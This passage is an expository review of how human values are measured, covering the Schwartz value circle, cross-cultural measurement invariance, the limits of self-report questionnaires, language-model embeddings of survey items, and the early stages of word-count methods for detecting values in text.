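Schwartz and Cieciuch repeated the mapping with the PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups. The map for all groups together put the 19 values in exactly the predicted order. All 49 individual maps matched this overall map well on the horizontal dimension, which separates social from personal values. On the vertical dimension, which separates growth from self-protection, 40 matched well, and those for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. Maps from more developed societies tended to match better on this dimension, with a correlation of 0.48.

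Societal security also lay closer to the centre of the circle than the other values because it correlated with the universalism values more than the theory predicts. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that both express concern for the wider society. The sanctions argument had both labels, societal security and universalism–concern. A formula that spaces the values equally round the circle probably exaggerates how bad it is for a detector to mistake one for the other.

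Part of the opposition on these maps comes from the scoring. Subtracting each person's overall average makes their 19 scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything and some values must correlate negatively. If all 19 varied equally, the average correlation would be −1/18, or about −0.06. But the subtraction does not determine *which* values oppose each other, so the predicted order is still a real finding.

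### Circles in people and in populations

Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts within a person. The maps, however, use correlations across people. Suppose two opposing values correlate at −0.5, and scores follow the usual bell curve. Of the people who are above average on one, a third are still above average on the other:

1/2 + arcsin(−0.5)/π = 1/3.

An AI system would often be wrong to conclude that a user who loves adventure cares little for tradition, even if the circle described the population perfectly.

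Testing for a circle within one person is harder, because a single questionnaire gives 19 scores and no correlations. A researcher could have the same person answer on many occasions, or check whether one set of scores rises and falls smoothly round the circle. The second check fails if applied directly to the scores. In the median scores that Schwartz and Cieciuch report for their 49 groups, societal security is at 0.32, the next value, tradition, is at −0.72, and the one after that, conformity–rules, is at −0.26. People in most places rate tradition low, so a researcher would first have to subtract the typical score for each value and then look for a smooth pattern in the remainder. The cross-national maps support the circle as a description of populations, but they don't show how many individuals fit it.

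### What makes scores comparable

Even a perfect circle in every country would not show that a score of 4.5 means the same thing in each. For that, researchers need a model of how a value produces an answer. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* gives the standard one, which in words is

answer = intercept + loading × value + error.

The value is how much the person really cares. The loading is how far the answer rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept reflects how readily people agree with the item regardless of how much they care, and the error covers everything else that affected this answer. Intercepts and loadings can differ between countries. Measurement invariance has three levels, depending on how much stays the same across countries.

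| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | The general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How values relate to attitudes, age, income and so on |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Suppose that people in two countries care equally about societal security, at an average of 4.5 points. The three items all have a loading of 1 and, in the first country, an intercept of 0, so the average answer to each is 4.5. In the second country, two items work in the same way. The third describes a person who wants a strong state, and because a dictatorship there used that phrase for decades, people who care just as much about security give it 0.9 points less. The averages are

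(4.5 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 3 = 4.5 and (4.5 + 4.5 + 3.6) / 3 = 4.2.

A researcher would report that the second country cares less about security. Subtracting each person's overall average only shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.28, because one item among 57 barely changes that average. The remaining gap is almost as large as real differences found in this field. In the data from 49 groups, the groups at the 25th and 75th percentiles for societal security differed by 0.31.

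A difference in loadings also distorts comparisons of how a value relates to other variables. If the third item had a loading of only 0.4 in the second country, a one-point rise in the value would raise the average score by 0.8 points instead of 1. Any link between security and, say, voting would then look different in the two countries, even if it were the same.

### The short European questionnaire

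Davidov and his colleagues tested all three levels in the European Social Survey. They first had to reduce the ten values to seven by merging power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. They also let four items measure a second value too. With these changes, the model passed at the configural and metric levels (CFI 0.91 for both). When they also required equal intercepts, CFI dropped to 0.82 and they rejected the model. They concluded that people in the 20 countries probably understand the seven values in the same way, but that researchers should not compare the countries' averages.

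Comparisons between fewer countries were still possible under *partial* scalar invariance, which requires at least two items for each value to have equal intercepts across countries. To compare Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts of five items differ. In that model, Spaniards scored 0.91 points higher on security, and Danes scored 0.40 points higher on hedonism.

They could also compare Danes with Belgians on all seven values, but Belgians with Spaniards on only five, excluding hedonism and stimulation. If the items worked identically in Denmark and Spain, and in Denmark and Belgium, they would also work identically in Belgium and Spain, so the tests presumably tolerate small differences that become too large when they add up. Researchers therefore can't rank 20 countries by linking pairs that each pass the tests.

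Passing an invariance test in one round of the survey also does not guarantee passing in the next. Anýžová (2014), in *Srovnatelnost Schwartzovy hodnotové škály v mezinárodních datech*, tested the sixth round (2012) and found configural and metric invariance for all seven values in only 10 of 23 countries. Even among those 10, the averages were not fully comparable. Within the Czech Republic, the seven values were comparable across rounds, but some comparisons between age groups or levels of education required merging groups. Comparability problems can therefore arise between people who share a language and a translation.

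Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, used a more lenient test on 274,447 answers to the survey from 15 countries over six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation passed only for some countries.

### Nineteen values in eight countries

Schwartz and his colleagues hoped a better questionnaire would solve some of these problems. For the 19 refined values, they replaced the earlier two-sentence items with single sentences, made every item about what is important to the person described, and gave each value three items. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, tested an early version in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. All 19 values passed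 at the configural and metric levels in almost all the countries, and 10 passed at the scalar level.

This was much better than the European survey's result, though for a somewhat artificial reason. Partial invariance requires two items that work alike, so a value measured by three items is more likely to pass than one measured by two. If each item independently had a 70 per cent chance of working alike in two countries, a value with two items would pass 49 per cent of the time and a value with three items 78 per cent of the time, even though the items themselves were no better. The researchers had also dropped nine items that measured their values poorly, which left nine values with only two items each. The samples were small, with about 3,000 people in all, and were 58 to 77 per cent women.

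Most of the same researchers reanalysed these data in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014). The usual test assumes that intercepts are exactly equal across countries, whereas the approximate test assumes that the differences between them follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95 per cent of the differences are smaller than 0.2. All 19 values passed the approximate test.

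Both analyses used the same answers, so the nine additional values became comparable only because the researchers tolerated larger measurement differences between countries. That may be reasonable. If the intercept of one of a value's three items is off by 0.2 points, the value's average is off by less than 0.07, which is too little to explain a half-point gap between countries. But the researchers say they need more simulations to establish how much difference is safe. The answer also depends on the use, since the same error would make a gap of 0.1 unreliable.

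### Nineteen values in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch's study is the largest test of the final version, the PVQ-RR. It uses data collected between 2017 and 2020 from 53,472 people, with 32 language versions. They counted a value as reliable in a group if its Cronbach's alpha was above 0.60. Fifteen of the 19 values were reliable in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction–thought was reliable in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. Humility, which was also the hardest value for detectors to identify, had an average alpha of 0.47.

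They tested invariance separately for the four higher-order groups of values. The table gives the CFI at each level of invariance. The usual rule allows the CFI to drop by at most 0.01 from one level to the next and also sets limits for other indices.

| Group of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
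| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |
| Self-enhancement, after changes to the model | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation passed the configural and metric tests. Self-enhancement failed the configural test because its RMSEA was too high. It passed that test after Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed two pairs of items to be more alike than their shared value explains, and then came close to passing the metric test. All four values failed the scalar test, with drops in fit of about seven to twelve times the limit.

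Schwartz and Cieciuch tested each group of values separately because they wanted to know whether neighbouring values can be told apart. The study therefore could not detect items that also reflect a value across the circle, the problem that required changes to the European model.

They suggest that the poor results for self-enhancement may reflect living conditions. Its model fitted worse in less developed societies, and they argue that people whose lives are insecure may have less reason to distinguish kinds of self-interest. However, self-enhancement was one of the two groups that did well in the 2018 study of the European survey, which used a different questionnaire. The two studies tested different levels of invariance, but the contrast suggests that much depends on the particular items and not just on the value.

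Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that researchers can compare how values relate to other things across cultures, and can also compare *hierarchies*, the order in which a culture ranks the values. The second conclusion seems too strong without equal intercepts. In their median scores, societal security ranks seventh of the 19 values. Lowering it by 0.28, as one awkward item did in the example above, would drop it to eleventh, below hedonism, achievement and face. A badly translated item can therefore change a country's measured ranking of values as well as its averages. The differences between the top and the bottom of the list are much too large for an error of this size to reverse, so researchers can conclude even without scalar invariance that people nearly everywhere rank benevolence above power.

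Results for a single country can also vary. The Chinese sample did well on most of Schwartz and Cieciuch's tests, but according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, earlier attempts to validate the theory in China were inconsistent.

### Whether a failed test matters

Some researchers think these tests are the wrong way to judge a scale. The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart made this argument about another measure, an index of "emancipative values" such as support for freedom of choice. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objects to treating "internal coherence" as the main standard of quality. He argues that a scale is good if it is strongly linked to the things that theory says it should predict, and that researchers should not discard such a scale because its items are less closely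 related to each other in some places than in others.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, add an argument from arithmetic. Suppose a survey asks two yes-or-no questions about freedom. If the same half of people in one country say yes to both, the correlation is 1. In another country, 95 per cent say yes to the easier question and half say yes to the harder one. The correlation there can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts the harder one also accepts the easier one, because almost nobody says no to the easier question. The questions look much less coherent in the second country, though people there may understand them in the same way. The paper argues that wide differences in averages, combined with scales that have a top and a bottom, cause much of the measurement failure that others attribute to culture. It also reports that this failure doesn't impair the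 index's links with other variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject each step. They first dispute the idea that items define a value instead of reflecting it. If items did define a value, they would not need to correlate, just as income and education can together define social status without correlating. Meuleman and his colleagues say that their opponents have given too little reason to think values work this way, and that this approach makes a scale harder to validate.

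They respond to the arithmetic by pointing to better statistical models. Some treat each answer as a band on a continuous scale, so they can detect a strong relation even when most answers are near the top. In the example with two questions, such a model would detect that nobody accepts the harder one while rejecting the easier one.

Their last objection matters most to anyone who validates a detector by what it predicts. Correlations with other variables are evidence that scores are comparable only if the scores are already comparable. Suppose three countries care equally about freedom, but translation shifts their scores by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and average schooling happens to rise in the same order. The scores will correlate strongly with schooling, as a theory of modernisation might predict, but only because of the translation. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* uses simulated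 data to show how country-level bias can strengthen correlations in this way.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, take a position between the two. They agree that researchers can mislead themselves by applying factor analysis mechanically to data that violate its assumptions. But they show, with simulations and survey data on attitudes to personal choice, that biased scores can still have all the expected correlations. Rudnev, who also defends the tests, reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense* (2016) that when he tried to apply them to a related index, it varied so much between countries that the analysis produced no solution. He still thinks the challenge has helped to clarify standard practice.

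*Against the Mainstream* (2023), a reply to both groups of critics, repeats that failed tests are inconclusive where averages differ widely. That seems right, as does the critics' point that good correlations are also inconclusive. The arithmetic explains less about the Schwartz questionnaires than about emancipative values. It mainly affects how strongly items correlate, which the metric test examines, and most Schwartz values pass that test. They fail the scalar test, which means that people in different countries who care equally about a value give different answers. Even if a failure does come from the ends of the scale, average scores are still hard to compare, because people in a country near the top have less room to report caring more.

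Passing an invariance test also doesn't guarantee that a comparison between countries is valid. If the intercepts of all three security items were 0.3 points lower in one country, perhaps because its people avoid strong answers, the whole difference would appear in the model as a difference in values. *To Check or Not to Check* makes this point in arguing that invariance is not sufficient for validity. It also argues that invariance is not necessary, since items may legitimately work differently for different groups.

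More recent papers mostly focus on how the scores are used. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the demand for invariance to concerns about fairness when a test score has serious consequences for an individual, and argue that it rarely suits comparisons between cultures. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that comparisons should not depend on passing invariance tests, but doubts that correlations with other national statistics can replace those tests. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries. If Kusano and colleagues are right about the history, the case for the strict standard is stronger for an AI system that acts for individual users than for a map of world cultures.

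### A circle from words alone

Language models offer a new way to study the questionnaires themselves. An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) computed embeddings for the 57 items of the PVQ-RR, which required no respondents. They compared the similarities between the items' embeddings with the correlations that Schwartz and Cieciuch had found in people's answers.

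At first, the embeddings of all 57 items looked similar, partly because the items share so much wording, such as "it is important to her". The researchers subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one, which left only what distinguishes the items. Opposing values then correlated negatively. This is the same operation as subtracting a respondent's overall average from their answers, with each position in the embeddings treated as one respondent. It guarantees some negative correlations but, as with human respondents, doesn't determine which pairs of items have them.

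The embeddings arranged the 19 values largely as human answers do. Across the 171 pairs of values, similarities from the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those from human answers, which accounts for 55 per cent of the variation. The map from the embeddings was roughly circular, with universalism and power on opposite sides. The best model's average Cronbach's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for people and about −0.05 for random numbers. Its alpha for humility was 0.46, almost the same as for people.

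Pellert and colleagues describe this as on par with human data, which is true of the alphas but too strong for the circle. The map's congruence with the human map was 0.88 on the first dimension and 0.82 on the second. Schwartz and Cieciuch used similar coefficients, counting those above 0.90 as a match and those below 0.85 as a clear mismatch. All 49 of their groups passed 0.90 on the first dimension. By that standard, the embeddings resemble the human average less than any of the groups did on the first dimension, and on the second they clearly differ from it, as three of the groups did.

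The result may mean that language models have learned how human values are organised. The model may instead be reproducing its training text, which could have included descriptions of the circle and the PVQ-RR items, since the questionnaire is freely available online. Pellert and his colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to matter much, because they gave the model no hint of what they were looking for.

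A third reading is that part of the structure comes from word meaning. Items about being wealthy and having the power that money brings are close in meaning, so a model will give them similar embeddings, and a person who agrees with one will probably agree with the other. Human data provide independent evidence for this. Schwartz and Cieciuch examined the trouble with self-enhancement and found that answers to "have ambitions" and "be successful" were more strongly correlated than their shared value explained. They noted that these two items were also closer in wording to each other than to the third achievement item. The humility result also supports this reading, because the three humility items are not close in meaning and people's answers to them correlate weakly.

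The circle could still reflect real motivations under the third reading. Words such as "wealth" and "power" may have acquired related meanings because people who pursue one also tend to pursue the other, and talk about the two together. Pellert and his colleagues suggest that embeddings and human answers draw on a shared "semantic space". To separate wording from motivation, researchers could write items that share words but express opposing values, such as wanting others to obey one's rules and wanting to obey others' rules. If people's answers follow the motivation while the embeddings follow the words, the circle reflects more than vocabulary.

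Whichever reading is right, returning a circle does not show that a model can measure people's values, because embeddings produce much of the circle without information about what any particular person cares about. The same doubt applies to the rough circle that Ye and colleagues found in bloggers' writing.

Pellert and his colleagues did not test other languages. Repeating the analysis on all the translations could help find faulty items. If an item moved towards a different value in one language, that would suggest its translation had changed the meaning. Psychologists could check by interviewing people about how they understood the item.

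### From answers to labels

The measurement model also applies to text, with a label in place of the answer. The intercept is how readily readers assign the label at a given level of emphasis on the value. This intercept can differ between languages even if nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 newspaper sentences in each of two languages, with the same content in both. In each set, 120 sentences are about protection from crime or war, and 40 are about pensions and unemployment benefits. In the first language, the usual word for security also covers social insurance, so annotators label all 160 sentences as appeals to security. In the second language it does not, so annotators label only the 120 about crime or war. The researchers then train a detector for each language, and each matches its own annotators perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00. As a result, the detectors label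 a third more sentences as appeals to security in the first language, although the content is the same.

Every label in the example is accurate by the standard of the readers who supplied it. F1 compares a detector with annotators in the same language, so it can't show that the two groups applied the category differently. High agreement among annotators wouldn't show this either, because the annotators within each group agree with one another.

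Researchers could test for this problem by having both groups label the same texts in careful translation. Survey researchers do something similar with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that everyone rates, so that differences in the ratings show differences in how people use the scale. If one group finds security in 30 of 100 shared texts and the other in 22, researchers can estimate the gap in intercepts before they compare any newspapers. The translations also need checking, because a warmer or more official word may change the value a text expresses.

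Using one multilingual model for every language would make the boundary more uniform, but perhaps by applying English conventions everywhere. Its labels could then be comparable across languages but differ from those local readers would give. A different problem arises when the model infers a single user's values. Writers in some languages routinely mention God or their parents in ordinary requests. A system that learned from English how much tradition is typical would correctly find tradition in such a message, but might then conclude that the user cares about it unusually strongly when they were only being polite.

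## Whether people's own reports are a sound standard

Suppose a program reads a year of a user's messages and ranks tradition above achievement among the user's values, but the user's own questionnaire ranks them the other way round. At least one is wrong, and researchers usually assume it is the program. For example, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe people's scores on the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire as "ground-truth" in *Value Portrait*. They showed people texts from two existing datasets and asked how similar each text was to their own thoughts. If a text labelled tradition reflects what traditional people think, people with high tradition scores should find it more similar to their own thoughts than other people do. Only 5 per cent of the texts from one dataset and 10 per cent from the other matched their labels in this way.

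Han and colleagues blame the mismatches on the labels, which they think mostly reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. But the questionnaire may have caused some of the mismatches. It has 21 questions, only two for most values, and errors in people's answers would weaken the link between scores and texts even if every label were right.

Self-report is the usual standard for the values a person holds because nobody else has seen as much of that person's life. It is also easy to collect, and everyone answers the same questions. But people can slant their answers, use the rating scale differently from one another, misread a question, or be wrong about themselves.

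### The wish to look good

Most people would rather seem kind than power-hungry. *Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Psychologists measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught". They assume that anyone who agrees with many of these statements is probably trying to look good.

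*The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* compared such a scale with the centred value scores of 73 people. Those who polished their image more reported caring more about universalism (a correlation of 0.28) and benevolence (0.26), and less about achievement (−0.28) and power (−0.36). Image management could explain between 7 and 13 per cent of the differences between people on each of these values, based on the squared correlations. With so few participants, the true correlations could be much smaller or larger.

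Even these shares may overstate the bias, because some people really do always obey the law, and someone who values conformity would agree with the statement honestly. Schwartz and three colleagues tested this explanation in *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997) with 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish students. They predicted that a scale measuring real concern for social harmony would correlate positively with conformity, security, benevolence and tradition, and negatively with values that challenge convention, such as hedonism and power. Both samples fitted the prediction, and the researchers found only weak evidence that a style of answering also affected the scores. In *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, Danioni and Barni (2021) found the same pattern for deliberate image management but a different one for self-deception, in which people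 believe their own flattering answers.

Comparing how people rate themselves and others gives some reason to doubt self-reports. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, had people fill in the 57-item questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once for "most other people". On the six-point scale, 361 Americans rated themselves 5.06 on average for benevolence and others 4.54. For power, they rated themselves 2.99 and others 4.07. Chinese and Malaysian participants also rated others higher than themselves on power, by 0.58 and 0.89 points respectively.

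If the participants resemble the people they were judging, the two averages can't both be right. Elster and colleagues conclude that people misjudge others, and they cite evidence that people judge friends and family fairly accurately but not broad social groups. But the figures would look the same if people judged others correctly and understated their own interest in power. In that case, Americans could be understating it by as much as a full point.

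An error that everyone shares affects only some comparisons. If all users understate how much they value power by one point, a questionnaire still correctly identifies which users value it most. But it places power too low in each user's own ranking, and an AI system that has to weigh one user's values against each other depends on that ranking.

### People who mark everything high

Researchers usually correct for this habit by centring, which means subtracting each person's average answer from their scores. The results in the table come from applying this correction to a questionnaire with only four questions, one for each value.

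| | Benevolence | Security | Tradition | Achievement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's answers | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla's centred scores | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| David's answers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| David's centred scores | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Carla's answers a month later | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Carla's centred scores a month later | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The correction removes the two-point difference between Carla and David and leaves them with identical priorities. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and for correlating values with other variables.

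But David may really care less about all four values than Carla does. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* cites evidence that people who give higher average ratings across all the value questions also report greater well-being. A depressed person's low ratings for everything could be accurate, in which case the correction would remove a real difference.

Centring also changes scores for values on which a person's answers stayed the same. A month later, Carla raises only her answer for achievement, but her centred scores for the other three values each fall by half a point. A researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that she had become less kind. The effect is smaller on the full questionnaire. If someone raises three answers by two points each, their other scores each fall by only about 0.11. According to the same paper on well-being, centring also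 makes answers to questions about the same value less consistent with each other.

Reporting both raw and centred scores shows whether a result depends on the centring. Elster and colleagues did so and found much the same pattern either way. *From Affect to Values*, which compares people's writing with their questionnaires, gives correlations for raw scores, centred scores and the average answer. If a program's scores agree with the questionnaire only before centring, the program may have detected how enthusiastic people are in general rather than what they value most.

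### Misread questions

If a respondent misreads one of the three questions for a value and answers 2 instead of 5, their average for that value falls by one point. If only two questions measure the value, it falls by 1.5 points. Researchers rarely see individual misreadings, but these make answers to related questions less consistent, which lowers Cronbach's alpha. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, alphas for the ten values ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 with the 21-item questionnaire and from 0.57 to 0.87 with the 57-item one.

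Some of that inconsistency has causes other than misreading. The short questionnaire measures power by asking about both wealth and authority, and a person can sensibly want one without the other. *Parent-child proximity and personality* again found the lowest alpha for humility and left it out of the analysis.

Even when people understand the questions, their scores depend partly on which ones they are asked. While preparing an experiment on language models, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, divided the 57 items into three sets of 19, each with one question per value, and gave all three sets to the same 100 people. Average scores for the four higher-order groups of values differed by up to 0.37 points between sets. The order of the people changed much less, since those who scored high on one set usually scored high on the others (average correlation 0.79).

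Those 100 people answered all three sets in one study, so the figures do not show whether their answers would have stayed the same over time. Researchers test this by giving the same people the same questionnaire weeks or months later. *Exploring Personality Traits, Values, and Attitudes toward Professionalism* reports test–retest correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.95 for a different inventory, which covers 24 values from friendship to money. Answers about some values barely changed, while others changed a good deal, either because people's priorities had changed or because the first answer was partly a guess.

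### What people know about themselves

People can be mistaken about their own values even when they answer sincerely and carefully. Maio and Olson found that people changed their value ratings after analysing their reasons, so the first ratings can't all have reflected settled self-knowledge.

Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by measuring reaction times. In the values version of the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. In one round, words about power share a key with words meaning "important", and in another, words about universalism share that key instead. Someone who is faster in the first round than in the second is supposed to associate power more closely with importance.

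The 73 people in the social desirability study also took two of these tests. In the questionnaire, they put benevolence highest and power lowest, but on average their reaction times favoured neither side. The test of power against universalism correlated at only 0.29 with self-reported power and −0.27 with self-reported universalism. The same paper cites meta-analyses that found average correlations of 0.21 and 0.24 between such tests and self-reports across many topics.

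Weak agreement does not show that the reaction times are right, since they may reflect how often people hear two words together rather than what they want. Behaviour is a better test. In a 2017 study by Dentale and colleagues, as described in the paper, participants divided imaginary money between themselves and someone else. Their reaction-time results were related to how they divided it, while their questionnaire answers were related only to what they *said* about their behaviour. This counts against treating self-reports as the truth, though participants lost nothing by giving away imaginary money.

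### What friends can see

People who know someone well can fill in the questionnaire on that person's behalf. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) found that the median correlation between these ratings and self-ratings was 0.47 for the four higher-order groups of values and 0.51 for the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits. Both medians rose above 0.65 after the researchers allowed for random error in the questionnaires.

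If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that when someone rates themselves above average on a value, an acquaintance also rates them above average about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Dobewall and colleagues call this remarkable accuracy, and it is good evidence that self-reports are more than private inventions. But it doesn't show that they are accurate, because friends learn about a person's values partly from what the person tells them. If a man has always described himself as adventurous, he and his friends may all believe it even if it isn't true.

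The result also provides a benchmark for value detection. A program whose scores correlated at 0.47 with people's questionnaire answers would match those answers about as well as ratings by someone who knows the person.

### Values in people's own words

A questionnaire can also fail by leaving out what a person cares about. When asked what guides their life, people may mention being a good mother, which is not on Schwartz's list. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) tested whether free descriptions capture more than a survey does. They had 767 people write for at least six minutes about their most important values, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The same people filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people directly rate the importance of 57 values.

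A program then grouped words that tended to occur together into themes. It found 16 themes in the essays about values, such as religion, honesty and family, and 27 in the accounts of the week, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it. Boyd and colleagues counted a value as linked to a behaviour if it explained at least 1 per cent of the differences between people in that behaviour, a correlation of 0.1. The survey scores were linked to 6 of the 27 behaviours, while the themes in the essays about values were linked to 14.

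The themes had slightly more chances to show a link because there were 16 of them and only ten survey values. With 767 people, chance alone would produce about 2.4 links for the themes and 1.5 for the survey values, a difference far too small to explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the value themes and the behaviours both came from essays by the same person, often in the same words. Someone who writes "church" when describing their values is likely to write it again when describing their Sunday, an advantage the survey did not have. In a second study, Boyd and colleagues applied the value themes to the posts of 130,828 Facebook users and removed the shared words from the behaviour themes. People's own words were again linked to many more behaviours than the survey was, although only 1,260 of the users had taken the survey. But removing shared words does not remove a shared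 style or topic, and this time both scores came from the same posts.

The word counts also make the same kind of mistake as the Personal Values Dictionary with the child's diary. One participant's essay scored over four times the average for the work theme, apparently in part because it included the phrases "I try my best" (to stay positive) and "hoping for the best".

Boyd and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are inadequate for accurately describing a person's mental life, but their results suggest only that a fixed list of ten values misses things that matter in everyday life. The study gives no reason to distrust people's own accounts, because the essays were also self-reports, written when the researchers asked people to describe their values. The links to behaviour were mostly weak for both methods, and the behaviour was also self-reported.

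### A conversation that moves the target

Self-reports are also a problem when the other measure comes from a conversation with an AI system, because the conversation may change people's answers. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 200 American adults in three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice for the person who posted it, and answered one of the three sets of 19 questions. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

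The rounds were the same for everyone except for what participants did in the second round before writing their advice. A quarter of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, a quarter with Claude and a quarter with Gemini, for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The remaining quarter read a fixed text, written by the same models, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

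To measure the effect, the researchers subtracted the importance of social values (conservation and self-transcendence) from that of personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement). Compared with the readers, people shifted towards personal values by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after talking to Claude and 0.31 after talking to Gemini. These shifts are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to between the 64th and 70th. After the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and +0.08 and no longer significant.

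In their raw answers, participants rated self-enhancement (their own success) substantially higher, while their ratings of self-transcendence (care for others) changed little. The higher ratings raised their overall averages, and subtracting those averages to centre the scores made self-transcendence appear to fall. Carla's scores changed in the same way.

The experiment does not show what caused the shift. Talking to a model took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text and required more effort, so thinking harder about the dilemma might have had the same effect without AI. The participants were all American, the dilemmas were other people's, and the researchers measured reported priorities rather than decisions. Newer models may behave differently from the ones tested.

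The shift still makes it harder to test a program's inferences. Suppose a user talks through a job offer with an AI system, which concludes that achievement is the user's top priority. The user then fills in a questionnaire that gives the same result. The match may not show convergent validity, because the conversation may have influenced both results, and by the evening the user might rank family first. Researchers can avoid this by giving the questionnaire before the conversation or some time after it. They can't easily correct for the shift afterwards, because it is about as large as the random error in one person's answers to a 19-item set, so it is detectable in the average of 50 people but not in one person's answers.

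It is less clear which answer the system should try to match. People's priorities quickly returned to normal, even though the next dilemma involved the same kind of conflict. This counts against the view that the conversation helped them discover what they really cared about, since a real discovery should have carried over. To follow a standing instruction, such as keeping Fridays free, the system needs to know the user's lasting priorities. But the user may decide on the job offer while the shift is still in effect, and a system that correctly inferred their current priorities could then be telling them the result of its own influence.

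### How much to blame on the questionnaire

Random error makes two measures agree less than the things they measure. If the errors in the two are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, 152 people wrote short stories about their lives and filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. Scores from a program that counted value-related words had an average correlation of 0.12 with the questionnaire. Suppose the questionnaire's reliability is 0.70 and that of the word counts is 0.50. The true correlation is then

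0.12 / √(0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 0.20.

Most of that small improvement comes from correcting the word counts. Correcting only the questionnaire would raise the figure from 0.12 to 0.14.

The formula leaves out systematic errors such as social desirability, but a pessimistic estimate can include them. If random error accounts for 30 per cent of the differences in questionnaire scores and image management for another 13 per cent (the highest figure in the study of 73 people), then 57 per cent reflects what people value. A program that inferred everyone's values perfectly would correlate with such a questionnaire at √0.57, or about 0.75. Self-deception could lower this maximum further, but nobody can yet estimate well by how much. Still, acquaintances' judgments correlate at 0.47 with the same kind of questionnaire, so faulty self-reports can't explain most of the shortfall of a program that reaches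 only 0.12.

A disagreement is more likely to be due to a fault in the questionnaire when it has no category for what a person cares about, when the person answers straight after a persuasive or absorbing conversation, or when two values are nearly tied. If the user in the opening example scored achievement only 0.2 points above tradition, different questions could have reversed the order, and the program may well be right. If the gap was two points, the program is probably wrong. Users asked to settle the matter will not always side with the questionnaire, since some people have preferred a language model's chart of their values to their own survey results.

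## Whether values read from a text match those of its writer

Testing directly whether programs can infer the values people hold requires both text they have written and their answers to a values questionnaire. These answers have the usual faults of self-report, but acquaintances' ratings of a person's values correlate with them at about 0.47, so a program that infers values well should come near that figure. Few studies have both kinds of data, and most of these studies tested programs that only count words.

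### Counting words

The best known of these programs is the Personal Values Dictionary, which gave the child's diary a score for power because it contained the word "money". In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) assigned more than 1,000 words each to one of the ten original Schwartz values. They refined and tested the list on 526 million words from Facebook updates, blogs, essays and books. The more often people use the words for a value, the higher they score on it. The method treats writing as a kind of behaviour and assumes that people who refer to a value are expressing it.

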